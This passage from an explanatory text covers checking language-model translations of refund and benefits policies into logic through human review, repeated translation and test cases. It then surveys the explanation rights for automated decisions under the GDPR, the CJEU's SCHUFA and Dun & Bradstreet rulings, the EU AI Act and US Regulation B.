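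The language has no negation. It can express the two correct refund rules, which don't contain "not", but it can't express the benefits program's condition that an applicant is not excluded. For now, it suits questions about what is in a database better than decisions under a policy with exceptions.

### Outside the derivation

A correct translation of the rules does not help if the facts are wrong. In Amazon's checks, the premises come from what the customer says. If a customer falsely claims to have a receipt, an accurate translation still gives the verdict VALID, even though the shop owes him nothing. A company can reduce this risk by taking such facts from its own records where it has them, but a missing or wrong record can harm the customer, as the example of Piet's namesake showed.

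Someone also has to choose which facts are relevant. A message that the kettle leaks after Nora dropped it may become `isFaulty`, because the shop's policy does not define a fault. In a similar example from AWS, a student wants to hand in homework late using a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return VALID for his claim. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, and AWS advises companies to treat such parts as a warning, but a company that reads only the verdict would miss it.

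The law may also give the customer rights that the policy leaves out. In many countries, a customer can have a claim against the seller for faulty goods long after 30 days. If the shop encodes only its own policy, the check will mark a correct statement of that right as INVALID.

### Human review

The most direct way to find a mistranslation is to have a person compare the rules with the text. Amazon's service makes this easier by splitting the source document into short statements and linking each rule to the statements it came from. It also scores how much of the document the rules cover and how closely they match it. A reviewer at the shop would see the faulty rule next to the sentence about receipts and might well notice that "unless" was mistranslated. The service generates the links and scores automatically, so a high score does not replace the reviewer's comparison.

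Rules are difficult to review, even for people used to them. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that determine who may use which files and services in a cloud system. Their tool describes exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model simplifies that description. The tool then measures how well the simplified version matches the exact one, and rejects it if the match is too poor. In a user study on reviewing policy changes, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

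This suggests that the shop should show its reviewer the rules' effects as well as their text. A reviewer could easily overlook `not faulty(X)` at the end of a long condition, but would see that "Customers get refunds only for items that work" is wrong. An office with thousands of rules could not describe all their effects so briefly, but it could describe the effects of each change.

### Repeated translation

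Another remedy is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. In Amazon's checks, the confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing, and the company using the checks sets the threshold. If four out of five models agree, the score is 0.8, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.9. AWS notes that a higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate findings and marks more text as ambiguous.

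Checking whether several models agree is a good way to catch occasional errors. If three models each misread 10% of sentences independently, all three will misread the same sentence only 0.1% of the time. But models are trained on similar text and tend to make errors on the same sentences. If they all interpret "unless" as introducing an exclusion, they will produce the same wrong rule, and it will receive a confidence score of 1.0.

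The confidence score covers the translations of the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, but not the translation of the policy. If the policy was mistranslated, the models can all agree that Nora's kettle is faulty and that she has a receipt, and the solver will still apply the wrong rule to these correct facts. The shop would have to translate the policy several times too, and ask a person to settle any differences.

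### Test cases

The shop could also test the rules on cases where it knows the right answer. Amazon's service tests the two kinds of translation separately. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, generated scenarios test whether the rules are correct, while sample questions and answers test the translation into logic. A scenario with a faulty kettle and a receipt would expose the misread "unless", and the sample questions would show whether the models translate "about a month" correctly.

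When a test fails, a language model can propose a repair. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs, gives the model the cases the program got wrong, along with similar ones it got right. The repair must not change any result that was already correct. *SCOPE* instructs the model to make a small, targeted change if the program gets most cases right, and allows a larger restructuring if it gets many wrong. This protects the test cases, but a repair can still change results for cases outside the test set.

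The shop can test all eight combinations of three yes-or-no conditions, but 20 conditions produce more than a million combinations, and a statute may have many more conditions than that. The shop can instead state a general requirement, such as that a fault never makes a customer worse off, and have a solver search for a counterexample. The same could have been done with the Robodebt rules. Given the mistranslated rule, the solver would find the case of Nora's kettle even if nobody had thought of it.

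Someone who understands the policy needs to write the expected results and the requirements. If the shop lets the language model write them too, the model may repeat its misreading of the policy, and the program will pass. When a person decides in advance that a customer with a leaking kettle and a receipt should get a refund, they settle what the policy means in that case, and the shop can ask them to defend the decision if a customer complains.

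## What explanations does the law require for automated decisions?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right to an explanation of many fully automated decisions, such as those made by lenders or benefits offices. This right applies whatever technique produced the decision. The AI Act adds another right to an explanation, but only for systems that count as AI, and it is unclear whether systems built on hand-written rules qualify.

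### Two articles of the GDPR

Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
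- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that such a law must give people at least the same three rights.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for that person.

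Neither article mentions a particular technique, so both can apply to the benefits program's three rules as well as to a neural network. But Article 22 does not apply if an official genuinely decides each case.

### When a score is a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The CJEU dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

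SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

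The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself affected people significantly. Calculating it therefore counted as an automated decision.

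On SCHUFA's view, OQ could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender would not have had the information to give one. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The ruling leaves open how heavily someone must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk score only selected files for officials to examine, so it is less clearly a decision than a score that nearly always leads to a refusal.

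### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found that she could not afford it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B argued that this would reveal a trade secret, but an Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. The company had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. The City Council of Vienna nevertheless refused to enforce the ruling, saying D&B had already explained enough, so CK went back to court.

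The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who said D&B should disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He said it should also provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must make clear which of their data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An organisation cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is too complicated.

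The court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. It also held that D&B would have to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had sent CK.

If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. An authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation against material the person never sees.

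### Would a proof tree be enough?

The CJEU did not rule on proof trees, rule lists or most kinds of post-hoc explanation, but its requirements give a good indication of whether each would suffice.

The proof of Piet's exclusion is short enough to become a letter:

> We refused the payment because our records contain a fraud penalty in your name. People with a fraud penalty cannot receive this payment. You meet the conditions on residence and income.

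This would probably satisfy the judgment, because it names the data and the rule that the office applied, and Piet can see what to dispute. A printout of a proof with several hundred steps would not, because the court rejected that kind of detailed description. The office would have to summarise the proof without leaving out the fact that Piet needs to challenge. It could probably also use a proof recovered from rewritten rules, since the court did not ask for a record of the engine's internal steps.

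A short rule list is also easy to explain. Suppose a phone operator uses this one, which a program has learned from past customers:

```
if       missed payments are more than 2      refuse
else if  age is under 25
         and years at address are under 1     refuse
else                                          accept
```

A 23-year-old with no missed payments moved house eight months ago. The operator can tell her that it refused her because she is under 25 and has lived at her address for less than a year. She can check both facts, and she knows that waiting four months would change the result. The judgment requires the operator to explain how it used her age, but not to show that using it was reasonable. A much longer list of rules would be harder to explain, because a person reaches the two-hundredth rule only by failing to meet the conditions of the first 199.

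A post-hoc explanation can meet the requirement if it is true of the model. The benefits office's learned model gives Piet a score of −1.9. Without the fraud penalty he would score 0.6 and receive the payment. He would also receive it with the penalty if his income were below 7,500, because his score at 7,500 would be 3 + 1 − 2.5 − (0.2 × 7.5) = 0. The office can confirm both statements by running the model on the changed data.

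But a letter that mentioned only the income would be true and still hide the penalty. Since Piet must be able to understand which data the office used, the letter would probably have to list those data as well.

An approximate rule or a language model's stated reasons would be riskier, because the organisation could not be sure they describe what the system "actually applied".

### Are hand-written rules AI?

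The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it does not have to.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that enable inference. But it excludes from the definition of an AI system any system based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A rule engine that applies a statute seems to fit both descriptions.

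The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to distinguish AI systems from simpler software. They include deductive engines, inductive logic programming and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which would cover MYCIN. They exclude basic data processing, which follows fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. Their examples include spreadsheets, database searches and software that averages survey responses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

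Three of the systems discussed so far would fall roughly as follows:

| System | Reason to count it as AI | Reason to exclude it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging formula | It produces a figure that affects decisions | It only carries out fixed arithmetic | Not AI |
| Datalog reasoner | It draws conclusions by logical inference | People wrote all the rules | Disputed |
| Learned rule list | A program derived the rules from data | The rules are simple and no longer change | AI |

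The operator's learned rule list probably counts as AI because, on the European Commission's reading, a system can do the required inference while developers are building it and does not have to keep learning once it is in use. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, but their examples are programs that always predict an average. The operator's list does more, because it treats people differently according to their age and payment history.

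Datalog is harder to place. One of the excluded database searches finds all customers who bought a certain product in the past month. In Datalog, such a search is a rule:

```
recent_customer(X)  if  purchase(X, kettle, D) and D <= 30
```

Here D is the number of days since the purchase. The engine applies this rule the same way it applies the benefits office's eligibility rule. If the search is only data processing, the benefits program may be too. The Bank of Italy's control rules look more like AI, since the engine follows chains of ownership and creates groups that nobody has listed. But the guidelines do not use recursion or the creation of new objects as the test.

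A narrow reading of the definition would leave little for the words "logic- and knowledge-based" to cover, because people write the rules of most expert systems. Under a broad reading, an office's three rules might count as AI if written in Datalog but not if written as ordinary if-statements in Python, even though both versions would make identical decisions. An agency that wanted to avoid the Act would then have a reason to choose Python, which would make the rules harder to inspect.

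The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. They list medical expert systems as AI but also refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". They say that each system needs its own assessment.

The word "solely" in recital 12 also raises a question about systems in which language models write the rules. If a model drafts a rule and an official approves it, the rule is arguably not defined solely by a person. The official's office might then be running an AI system, even though the language model has no part in the decisions.

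### Explanations and logs under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and most systems that assess creditworthiness.

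Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Together, the two laws leave a gap:

| System | Computer decides alone | Official decides using the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that do not count as AI | GDPR | Often neither |
| High-risk learned model | GDPR | Article 86 |

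In the top right cell, a person might still rely on the SCHUFA judgment if officials almost always followed the output. National administrative law may also require the agency to give reasons.

The gap matters because a system can do great harm without being AI in the Act's sense. A European version of Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside the Act, as would the strict Dutch repayment rule for childcare benefits. The Dutch risk model would probably fall inside it. One defence of the gap is that data protection and administrative law already covered ordinary software, but those laws then have to provide all the protection for systems outside the Act.

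High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. Suppliers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The logs would help an auditor, but the Act does not require a proof of each decision, and the logs may already have been deleted if someone discovers an error a year later.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports the same dates in the compromise text. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, and its own starting date was 2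 August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Articles 15 and 22 have not changed since the two judgments, but the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop framing Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states' first compromise draft left this change out.

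The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position could affect requests under Article 15. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it could show that the requester intended abuse, for example by sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm. This would probably not have affected CK's request, since she wanted to know why she had been turned down. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

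### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The duty applies whether a person, a set of rules or a learned model made the decision.

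Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for denying credit. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application did not meet its internal standards. But the regulation's official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a lender used the phone operator's rule list, its notice could give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning the one-year threshold. The applicant would know which fact to check, but not that waiting four months would help.

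A lender that uses a scoring model has to work out which factors were the principal reasons for the decision. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different factors for the same person, and the commentary allows either.

The duty to give reasons still applies in 2026. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed narrowing other parts of the rule, mainly those on discrimination. It cannot abolish the duty by changing the regulation, because Congress put that duty in the Act itself. The Act covers only credit, so it would not help Piet find out why a benefits office had refused him.
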